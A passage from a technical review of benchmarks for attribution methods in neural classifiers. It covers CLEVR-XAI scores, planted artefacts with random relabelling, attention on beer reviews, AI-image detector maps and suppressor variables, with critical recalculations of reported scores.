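Arras and colleagues tested a Relation Network, which they trained on CLEVR's original 70,000 training images and roughly 700,000 questions. Four convolutional layers turn the image into a small grid of features, and a separate component encodes the question. The network combines pairs of grid positions with the question, adds up the results and chooses one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. Its accuracy was between 72.2% and 93.0% on question types that involve counting, and at least 94.2% on every other type.

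The comparison covers eleven methods, counting excitation backpropagation, a simple version of LRP, as its own method. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation pass gradients backwards through the network but discard negative values. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal at neurons that were inactive when the network processed the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

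Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark itself. They tried several settings and ten ways of merging the three colour values at each pixel, then kept the combination that scored highest on the simple questions. Integrated gradients, for example, had a mass accuracy of 0.27 with a black reference image, but 0.71 with one in the average colour of the training images. Black works badly here because the scenes' grey background differs from it everywhere. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend.

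The tuning also selected squared attributions for mass accuracy, and squaring raises the scores of informative maps. At a prevalence of 2.6%, a map with a contrast of 10 has a mass accuracy of 0.21. Squaring its values raises the contrast to 100 and the mass accuracy to 0.73, although the map shows the same pattern. For plain gradients, the chosen settings square the values twice. The results are therefore best cases and aren't comparable with mass accuracies from benchmarks that use plain absolute values.

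### Scores on simple questions

The table gives average scores for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The first three columns show the shares of total attribution that fall on the queried object, the other objects and the background. The first column is the mass accuracy for the single-object mask, and the first two add up to the mass accuracy for the all-objects mask. Chance values come from the average mask sizes.

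| Method | Queried object | Other objects | Background | Rank, queried object | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
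| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradients | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gradients × input | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Chance | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

LRP scores clearly higher than integrated gradients in mass accuracy on the queried object. The two methods score about the same when the mask includes all objects, because integrated gradients places 0.26 of its attribution on objects the question doesn't ask about. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the network uses those objects.

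Some methods lose points mainly because of background noise, not because they highlight the wrong object. Only 72% of guided backpropagation's attribution falls on objects, but about 80% of that share is on the queried object, compared with 89% for LRP and 73% for integrated gradients. Marking every object evenly would give 16%. Arras and colleagues note that guided backpropagation failed earlier tests in which researchers randomised the network's weights, whereas Grad-CAM passed them. They argue that those tests strayed too far from the actual prediction. The findings need not conflict, since the earlier tests used image classifiers, which are not given questions.

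Grad-CAM's poor result is probably due largely to the network. With the layer sizes that Arras and colleagues give, the last convolutional layer is a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers about 335 pixels of the image, while the average small target covers 189. The question also enters the network only after this layer, so the grids of activations are the same for every question about a scene. The question can affect Grad-CAM's attributions only through the single weight for each grid, so two objects that activate the same grids get similar attributions. Arras and colleagues similarly argue that averaging the gradients over all positions dilutes the information they contain.

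Some of Grad-CAM's maps were zero everywhere, and Arras and colleagues left them out.

### Scores on complex questions

For complex questions, Arras and colleagues kept the same settings and scored the maps against all four masks. They left out counting questions, which make up a third of the complex set, because the network was less accurate on them. They also left out questions about whether an object exists when the answer was "no".

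| | Unique | First non-empty | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prevalence | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LRP, mass | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients, mass | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation, mass | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad, mass | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM, mass | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| LRP, rank | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
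| Integrated gradients, rank | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Guided backpropagation, rank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad, rank | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM, rank | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM's mass accuracy more than doubles from the unique mask to the all-objects mask, but the larger mask accounts for the entire rise. If we treat the averages as coming from one image, Grad-CAM's contrast falls slightly, from 3.3 to 2.7. For integrated gradients, the contrast rises from about 38 to 168, because most of the attribution that misses the unique objects falls on other objects.

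Arras and colleagues note that the scores of LRP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on the unique mask are less than 0.08 below their scores on simple questions, and conclude that these methods still reveal the important objects when the question is complex. However, the average target is twice as large as for simple questions. By the same rough calculation, LRP's contrast drops from about 210 to 85 and that of integrated gradients from about 90 to 38, proportionally a much bigger decline than in their scores. Guided backpropagation's mass accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.65, while its contrast falls from about 51 to 34.

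### Larger objects

Arras and colleagues also report scores for simple questions whose target has more than 1,000 pixels. This selects large objects near the front of the scene that other objects don't hide much. They don't break the scores down by the number of objects in the scene.

| Method | Mass, all targets | Mass, over 1,000 pixels | Rank, all targets | Rank, over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
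| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradients | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

They attribute the improvement to easier questions, but the chance value also rises, from 0.03 to between 0.06 and 0.12. LRP's contrast falls from about 210 to between 70 and 155, so its higher mass accuracy isn't evidence that its maps separate large objects from their surroundings better.

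Target size also changes the ranking of the methods. Plain gradients score 0.22 lower than integrated gradients in mass accuracy over all targets, but 0.02 higher on the large ones. Someone who tested only large objects might conclude that integrated gradients weren't worth the extra computation.

Keeping only the questions that the network answered with a probability above 0.99999 had a smaller effect, raising LRP's mass accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90. Arras and colleagues suggest that an uncertain network may spread its attention over several objects, in which case a faithful map would score lower.

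### Does the network use only the masked objects?

Samek says of the questions that "we know exactly what the model has to look at" (*Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD). The designers know which objects the program uses, but a network that has learned from examples may reach the same answer in another way.

Arras and colleagues have a good case for excluding the background. It looks much the same in every scene, and because objects often overlap, a network can't easily recognise a shape from the empty space around it. They acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, even though a shadow could help reveal an object's shape.

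Arras and colleagues use questions about colour to justify excluding the other objects, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. If the network used other objects for other types of question, scores should be higher on colour questions alone than on all questions. The scores were nearly the same. LRP scored 0.87 on colour questions and 0.85 on all questions, and integrated gradients scored 0.70 and 0.71. They conclude that the network focuses mainly on the target whatever the question.

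This check uses attribution maps to validate the masks meant to test attribution maps. It also can't detect anything the network does for every type of question. For example, to find "the rubber ball", the network may compare it with the other balls, whether the question is about its colour or its size. The Relation Network's design encourages such comparisons because it processes positions in pairs.

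Questions about size are a clearer problem. Small objects fill between 40 and 548 pixels and large ones between 125 and 2,040, depending on their distance and how much of them is hidden, so an object of 300 pixels could be either. The network may need to judge the object's distance or compare it with other objects, and attribution on those other objects would then be correct.

Other questions can't be answered from a small set of objects. The unique mask for "How many objects are left of the grey cube?" contains only the cube, even though the answer depends on everything to its left. To answer "no" to a question about whether an object exists, a network must rule out every object in the scene. Arras and colleagues leave out both kinds of question. The remaining "yes" questions have the redundancy problem described earlier, because one matching object is enough to answer them.

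The network may also exploit regularities in the questions. If sizes are random, the chance that some other object has the same size as the shiny sphere is 75% in a scene with three objects and 99.8% in a scene with ten. A network could learn that the answer is usually "yes" in crowded scenes. Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR to have minimal biases of this kind. Removing this one would require balancing the answers for each number of objects, not just overall.

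There is some evidence that the image alone reveals little. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, found that a classifier given only the scenes predicted the queried object's material with about 58% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The opposite test, with only the questions, would measure how much the wording gives away.

Arras and colleagues score maps only for questions the network answers correctly, because a network that answers wrongly may have used the wrong object. In one example, the network answered "brown" for a yellow rubber ball. Every method scored 0.0, and the maps highlighted a small brown cylinder. Using the wrong object can also produce a correct answer by luck, but this should be rare. A wrong object has the right material about half of the time, so lucky answers should be no more common than wrong ones, which the network gives to 1.8% of simple questions.

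A tester could check the premise more directly by re-rendering each scene without some of the other objects and seeing whether the network's output changes. The new scenes would still resemble the training data as long as at least three objects remained.

### Later uses of the scenes and the scores

In 2026, Katakam reused the scenes without the questions and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to decide whether most of the objects were metal or rubber. He kept 4,952 scenes in which at least 60% of the objects shared the queried material, and the network was 91.5% accurate. The target was the all-objects mask, since the answer depends on more than one object.

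| Method | Pointing game | IoU | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Gradients | 0.282 | 0.124 | 0.162 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.151 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.108 | 0.179 | 0.169 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.002 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.000 | 0.149 | 0.165 |

AGOP-Global, one of the methods Katakam proposes, averages squared gradients over the training set and returns the same map for every image. He reports that its IoU is 37% higher than integrated gradients'. But integrated gradients scores below the random map, and AGOP-Global scores only 0.019 above it. All the mass accuracies are within 0.015 of the random map's. Removing pixels in order of attribution had exactly the same average effect for integrated gradients as for the random map.

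These results don't overturn the ranking by Arras and colleagues, because the network, task and settings all changed. Integrated gradients, for example, used the black reference image that had worked badly in the original benchmark. Grad-CAM had a grid of only 2 × 2 cells, because the images were 64 pixels wide.

Researchers have used the two scores more widely than the scenes. *Extremal Contours* (2025) applies both scores to 100 photographs from each of two collections, and merges the annotations of several objects into one target. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) measures mass accuracy against object outlines in ImageNet photographs. Baer, who applies the principle of CLEVR-XAI to time series, warns that generating the data may introduce unintended differences between the classes, which a model can use instead of the intended feature.

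## Planted artefacts that the model has to use

The designer of a rendered scene has to argue that the network uses the object mentioned in the question. A designer who plants an artefact in the training data, such as a watermark on every image of one class, has more control and can also arrange the rest of the data so that no network can be accurate without the artefact. Early benchmarks planted cues but left the networks other ways to reach the right answer.

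### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations, so the object gives no clue to the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object network relied on the pasted objects far more than the scene network did. Removing them cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

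One of their tests compares the two networks' maps of the same image. It rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, averages the values over the object's pixels, and subtracts the scene network's average from the object network's. A method that outlines the object regardless of the network's task scores about zero. The object's region has the same size and shape in both maps, so neither prevalence nor dispersion can favour one network over the other.

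The difference still depends on how a method spreads its values. If a smooth map gives the object an average of 0.8 in one network and 0.4 in the other, the score is 0.4. A map with a few extreme pixels might give 0.10 and 0.01, which scores only 0.09 although the ratio is 10 instead of 2. This may partly explain why plain gradients scored low on this test but well on another, which compared maps of the same scene with and without the pasted object. That test counts how often the object's region gets less attribution when the object is there, as it should in the scene network. Random regions pass about half the time, whatever their size. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed most often.

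Yang and Kim also trained scene networks on data where a dog appeared in every image of some classes and in no others. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognised 97% of the forests with a dog and 78% of those without one. Yang and Kim expect the dog to get more attribution in this network than in one where every class has dogs. The 19-point drop makes that reasonable, but the network could still usually recognise a forest without the dog. Zhou and colleagues object that the scene also determines the label, so a network could rely on it entirely, and a low attribution for the dog would then be correct. They add that images with a cue removed differ from the training images, and this unfamiliarity may cause part of the fall in accuracy.

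### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their dataset on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images was 97% accurate on backgrounds without any animals, so they used the background as the target region.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of fifteen methods with two reference maps, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first reference was white for the background and black for the animal. The second was the method's own map of the background without an animal, blacked out where the animal would be. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second reference, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the background. On the first reference, thirteen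 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad, which had the highest score on the second (0.98), scored only 0.075.

This is probably because VarGrad concentrates its attribution on a few pixels, so its maps are mostly dark. SSIM gives a dark map a low score against a white reference and a high score against another dark map. A reference derived from the method itself mainly tests whether the method treats the same background consistently. An edge detector that ignored the network would probably score well too, because the edges of the bamboo are the same with or without the dog.

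The choice of target is also doubtful. Accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the animals. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset that was also accurate on the animals alone. They also point out that cutting out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background, so a map that highlights the dog's outline could reflect the network's use of either the dog or the background.

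### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to destroy the other cues before planting a new one. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Collect photographs of two classes, such as two species of tern.
2. Give each photograph a new label, which is the old one with probability r and the other one with probability 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the new label is a coin toss, and nothing in the photograph predicts it.
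3. Change part of the photograph according to its new label. For example, add a watermark to every positive image and leave the negative ones unchanged.
4. Train a network on these images and labels, and test it on further images prepared in the same way.

A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. When r = 0.5, a network that scores above 50% is either using the watermark or doing so by chance. Zhou and colleagues use the binomial distribution to bound the probability of chance success. With 200 test images, a network that ignored the watermark would reach 60% accuracy about 0.3% of the time, and 95% accuracy less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

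The same procedure would work on the four-by-four toy dataset. After the coin tosses, half of the white squares would have the label "blank" and half of the blanks the label "square". If we then whitened the bottom-right pixel of every image whose new label is "square", a model could beat chance only by using that pixel.

In the earlier benchmarks, the labels kept their original meaning (r = 1). The bound is then 1, so even perfect accuracy could not prove that a network uses the planted cue.

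Even with r = 0.5, a network can classify every image correctly while features other than the watermark affect its score. Suppose a network adds 10 to the score when it finds the watermark and subtracts 10 when it does not, while the bird's plumage shifts the score by up to 3 either way. The network is always right, but a faithful map could give the plumage 3/13, or 0.23, of the attribution. Zhou and colleagues expect a mass accuracy close to 1 from networks that are almost always right. This is plausible because training does not consistently reinforce the use of plumage that does not predict the label, but high classification accuracy alone does not guarantee it.

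### Evidence from a missing watermark

A network can also base a prediction on the absence of an artefact. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A network may use only the top edge and predict "negative" whenever the watermark is missing there. For a negative image, a faithful map then highlights the empty top edge and not the watermark along the bottom edge.

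Zhou and colleagues therefore score every map against the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the manipulations could change. In this example, this region includes both edges for every image. They criticise both earlier benchmarks for using only the region of the manipulation applied to the class being explained, because doing so can count a correct map as wrong.

Treating both edge strips as one target region makes the target larger and more scattered. If each strip fills 5% of the image, the joint region fills 10%, which doubles the chance value of mass accuracy, and its two pieces lie on opposite sides of the image. A faithful map may mark only one of them. The omission would not lower mass accuracy, but rank accuracy would fall to about 0.53.

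Even when there is only one kind of artefact, the joint region can be much larger than the artefact. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the watermark appeared at a random place inside a fixed rectangle, and the whole rectangle counted as the target.

### Bird photographs with five artefacts

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks of the ResNet-34 type, each on a pair of similar bird species with r = 0.5. Each network's positive images had one of five artefacts:

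- blurring outside a central circle
- dimming towards the centre
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours
- a vertical stripe with random pixels
- a watermark of the letters "IMG" and four digits

They then scored five attribution methods on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. They plotted mass accuracy with absolute values against the share of the image that the target filled. A faithful method should score close to 1 at every target size.

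None of the five methods tested (SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) consistently scored close to 1. SHAP did best, with a mean score of 0.69 for targets that filled an average of 40% of the image, but its success depended strongly on the type of artefact.

The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network tries to detect a watermark and outputs "negative" by default if it finds none. They add that methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily create one. The blank toy image is a simpler case of the same problem, because it has nothing to blacken. A map of a negative prediction may therefore be misleading even when the same method works on positive ones.

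In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied the artefacts' visibility while keeping the target region fixed, so the chance value stayed the same. SHAP's score rose with the visibility of the watermark, but no other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend. The researchers note that people need attribution maps most for artefacts they would not notice themselves. The watermark result is hard to interpret, however, because they made the watermark more visible by enlarging its font from 7 to 15 pixels, which also increased the number of pixels that carry the cue.

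They also varied r from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird again predicted the label to some degree. Shapley values can indicate how much credit the artefact should then get. Consider a network that is always right. Its accuracy is 1 whenever the artefact is available, at most r with only the rest of the image, and 0.5 with neither. Averaging over the two orders in which the artefact and the rest can be added gives

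credit for the artefact ≥ ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r)

The total credit is 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r. This is 0.7 for r = 0.8 and 0.5 for r = 1.

SHAP's scores on watermarks fell as r rose, and plain gradients followed the predicted range on images that had the watermark. Even SHAP's scores did not follow the pattern for the other artefacts. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying. However, the calculation divides credit for accuracy over a whole dataset, while each map explains a single output. A map outside the range isn't necessarily wrong when r is well above 0.5.

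### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues' text experiment has a much more scattered target. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The articles were the only clue to the label and made up 7.9% of the words.

One experiment used the weights of a network's attention layer as the attribution map. The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, their average share was 10.3%.

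The table converts these results and SHAP's into contrast. Zhou and colleagues don't report contrasts. The last column is a calculation from their averages.

| Map | Share of input in target | Mass accuracy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, bird photographs | 0.40 | 0.69 | about 3.3 |
| Attention, one network | 0.079 | 0.086 | about 1.1 |
| Attention, average of 11 runs | 0.079 | 0.103 | about 1.3 |

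A grammatical article got barely more attention than any other word, while SHAP gave a target pixel about three times as much attribution as a background pixel.

The conversion is rough because a contrast calculated from average mass accuracy and average prevalence can differ from the average of the contrasts on individual photographs. Suppose the artefact filled 10% of half the photographs and 70% of the rest. A method with a contrast of 7 on every photograph would then have an average mass accuracy of 0.69 at an average prevalence of 0.40, the same as SHAP. If every target filled 40%, a method that produced perfect maps for half of the photographs and noise for the others would average 0.70. Since SHAP worked much better on some artefacts than on others, a single contrast for all of them probably hides large differences.

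Redundancy can't explain the low attention scores. A review of 100 words has about eight articles, and any one of them reveals the label, so a faithful map could omit most of them and still have a mass accuracy of 1.

The design of the network may explain part of the result. Before the attention layer, another layer processes the review in both directions and gives each word a representation that can include information about other words. The network can therefore get information about an article from a neighbouring word's representation. The attention weights may correctly show which representations the network uses without showing which words matter. This spread of information between words would lower the score more for single scattered words than for a continuous passage.

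In a harder version of the test, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the review's label. The articles in the other half were all the same randomly chosen word. When the label-dependent articles were in the second half, they made up 3.8% of the words and received 12.0% of the attention on average. The other articles made up 4.1% of the words and received 12.6%. Both groups received about three times as much attention as their share of the words, so attention was concentrated on articles whether or not they depended on the label.

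When the useful articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, and the useless ones received 5.9%. The standard deviation for the useful articles was 25.7 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. One run at 93% and ten runs at about 8% would produce almost the same average and spread. Zhou and colleagues observed one network that attended almost exclusively to the useful articles, but the pattern did not persist when they retrained it.

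The articles can be found even when they are scattered. Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the original test, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, apart from one that tended to select the first few words. In the harder version, they often selected useless articles as well, especially if they had been trained to select words by reinforcement learning.

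### Comparison with a network that ignores the artefact

Designers can also test whether a network uses an artefact by changing the artefact after training. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays with planted patches of noise. Moving the patches to the opposite class reduced its accuracy from 100% to 0%. A classifier that relied on signs of pneumonia would have stayed accurate, so the drop is strong evidence that the patches determined its decisions.

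Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a similar check in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To test a network, they added the artefact to test images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the planted artefact. They classified a network as relying on an artefact if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and class.

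The normal networks serve as a control, which a target region alone cannot provide. If a method marks the tag in a network that does not use it, marking the tag in a network that does is poor evidence that the method has found what the network uses. The table shows the SSIM between each method's maps and a reference that marks only the tag.

| Images and network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
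|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the reference slightly better when the network ignored the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are prone to false alarms. Some of the similarity may come from the choice of score, because SSIM also rises when a map is dark where the reference is dark. The tag is small, so most of the reference is dark, and a sparse map could score fairly well without marking the tag. Measuring mass accuracy inside the tag for both networks would distinguish between these explanations.

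All four methods did poorly at showing that the model relied on the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues say this agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings on artefacts that are hard to see.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Yang and Kim argue that a planted cue is an easier test than a natural one. Passing it would not guarantee that a method works on real images, but a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too. Zhou and colleagues recommend that each project first train a model that must use a known cue, and check that the chosen method reveals it, before examining the real model.

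This reasoning depends on the planted cue being easier to find than natural cues. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists natural cues that models have used, including pen marks around skin lesions, chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs and the position of patients with Covid-19. A method that misses a planted watermark might well miss a pen mark, but one that misses a faint colour shift over a large stripe could still find the pen mark, which is compact and visible. Zhou and colleagues' results differed greatly between artefacts, which suggests that failure on one cue predicts failure on similar cues better than it predicts failure in general.

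Natural cues also differ from planted artefacts in how much a network depends on them. After random relabelling, the planted artefact is the only useful information in the image, whereas an image with a hospital marker may also contain real signs of disease. Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether a network uses the marker or the signs of disease. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, and cites a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital markers.

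The correct attribution map is harder to define when a model depends only partly on an artefact. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies an attention head, one of the units that compute attention in a transformer, that focused on annotation text in 62% of clinical chest X-rays. Interventions confirmed that the text caused this focus. Yet disabling the three such heads the researchers found had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.53). They conclude that the signal is spread too widely through the network for this test to detect. The text may instead have little influence on the output, in which case a faithful map should not highlight it.

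A tester who plants a cue knows where to look, but someone examining a real model usually doesn't. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend various models. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the models with a planted cue a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. Without a warning, no explanation method led participants to clearly reject these models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may still be able to detect unknown cues. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from existing tests might not transfer to real debugging.

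### Local edits and AI-image detectors

*Explaining AI-Image Detection*, from July 2026, tests attribution maps on a more realistic task in which the model does not have to use the known region. The researchers trained detectors to separate real product-review photographs from fully AI-generated ones, then applied the detectors to 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area. The target was the area they had asked the tool to change.

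In the 183 photographs edited with GPT Image 2, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the target, compared with 1.14% for Flux and 0.19% for Bria. In 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the changed area lay outside the target than inside it.

An early version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. When the researchers blurred the areas that each map marked as important, the detector's score never fell significantly more than it did with a random map. This result depended on the detector, because an attribution method has little to explain when the detector barely reacts to an edit. A later version detected 75 of 200 edited photographs, and twelve of seventeen maps beat the random one on those 200. Eight of the seventeen did so on 60 fully generated images.

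The table shows some of the results for the later detector on the edited photographs. The centre and edge maps are controls computed without the detector. The researchers propose the region ensemble, which combines three maps based on segments of the image, and pool decomposition, which divides credit among the parts of the image that the detector's final pooling layer combines.

| Map | Gain over random in removal test | Average precision | Mass accuracy | Pointing game |
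|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Centre | 0.037 (not significant) | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edges | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.240 |

The removal test and the localisation scores gave conflicting results. The edge map scored highest in the pointing game among maps that worked on all 200 photographs, but it did not pass the removal test. Pool decomposition passed the test, although its average precision was lower than the random map's. Its maps may still be correct, because the detector had learned from fully generated images, whose traces can appear anywhere, and the editing tools sometimes left traces outside the target.

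Target size also affected the comparison with the centre map. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble had a higher average precision than the centre map, at 0.336 against 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, the centre map had the higher average precision, at 0.925 against 0.743, probably because a very large edit almost always covers the middle of the photograph.

The random map's pointing score of 0.075 is surprisingly low, since its mass accuracy suggests an average prevalence of about 0.17. Over 200 photographs, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The score may be low because the noise pattern was the same for every photograph and peaked in a place that few edits covered.

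The removal results have their own weakness, because the researchers tested the later detector only with blurring. On the early detector, replacing the marked areas with an average colour instead turned the segment-based methods' advantage into a disadvantage.

The same detectors had learned to recognise file formats, a natural cue that no localisation score can test. The real photographs had come as WebP files and the generated ones as JPEG files. A detector trained on them had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999, which fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP. Compression leaves traces throughout an image, so the target region would be the whole image, and every map would have a mass accuracy of 1.

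## Simple shapes on structured backgrounds

Random relabelling can ensure that nothing outside a planted artefact predicts the label. A model may still use the rest of the image, because pixels that carry no information about the label can help it interpret the pixels that do. Pixels that help in this way are called suppressor variables. They undermine the assumption that an accurate model uses only the target region, even when that region contains all the information about the label. XAI-TRIS, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, includes suppressor variables by design.

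### Two inputs that share the same noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate the problem with a model that has only two inputs. The label z is either 1 or −1, and the inputs are

x1 = z + noise

x2 = the same noise

For example, x1 could come from a microphone near a speaker, and x2 from a second microphone that picks up only the hum of the room. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A model that uses only the sign of x1 is right 63% of the time, and one that uses only x2 can do no better than chance. But x1 − x2 equals z, so a model that subtracts x2 from x1 is always right.

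The table shows how several methods explain this model when the label is 1 and the noise is −3, so x1 = −2 and x2 = −3.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's weights) | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs drawn independently | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs inferred from known ones | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Removal test (rise in average squared error) | 10 | 9 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

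Only the last method gives x2 no attribution. The inferring version of Shapley values gives it some because it follows relationships in the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that x2 becomes related to the label once we know x1, because x2 reveals how much of x1 is noise. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as a form of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect. Here, the causes are the label and the noise, and the effect is x1.

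The removal test gives the suppressor almost as high a score as the signal, so it can't serve as a neutral check on the other methods. Keeping only the highest attributions doesn't help either. If x2 recorded the noise at a third of its size, the best model would be x1 − 3x2, which gives the suppressor three times the weight of the signal.

Wilming and colleagues found that all the methods giving x2 exactly zero used statistics of the training data. The weights alone don't show that x2 is a suppressor, because a model with the same weights could be combining two pieces of evidence about the label if the two inputs were independent measurements.

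### Is it a mistake to mark x2?

If ground truth means a relation to the label, the target contains only x1, and the gradient map's mass accuracy, computed with absolute values, is 0.5. The accuracy rises to 1 if ground truth means use by the model, because the target then contains both inputs.

Haufe and colleagues take the first view because of how people use attribution maps. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model adjusts for age, and most methods will mark age as important. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may reject a sound model. An auditor may conclude that the model discriminates by age, and a researcher may look for an effect of age that doesn't exist.

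Those who take the second view reply that a method should describe the model as it is. Chen and colleagues argue that attributions true to the model are the best choice for most applications, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. In the two-microphone example, the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 63% if the second microphone fails and records only zeros, and a map with no attribution on x2 would not show that risk.

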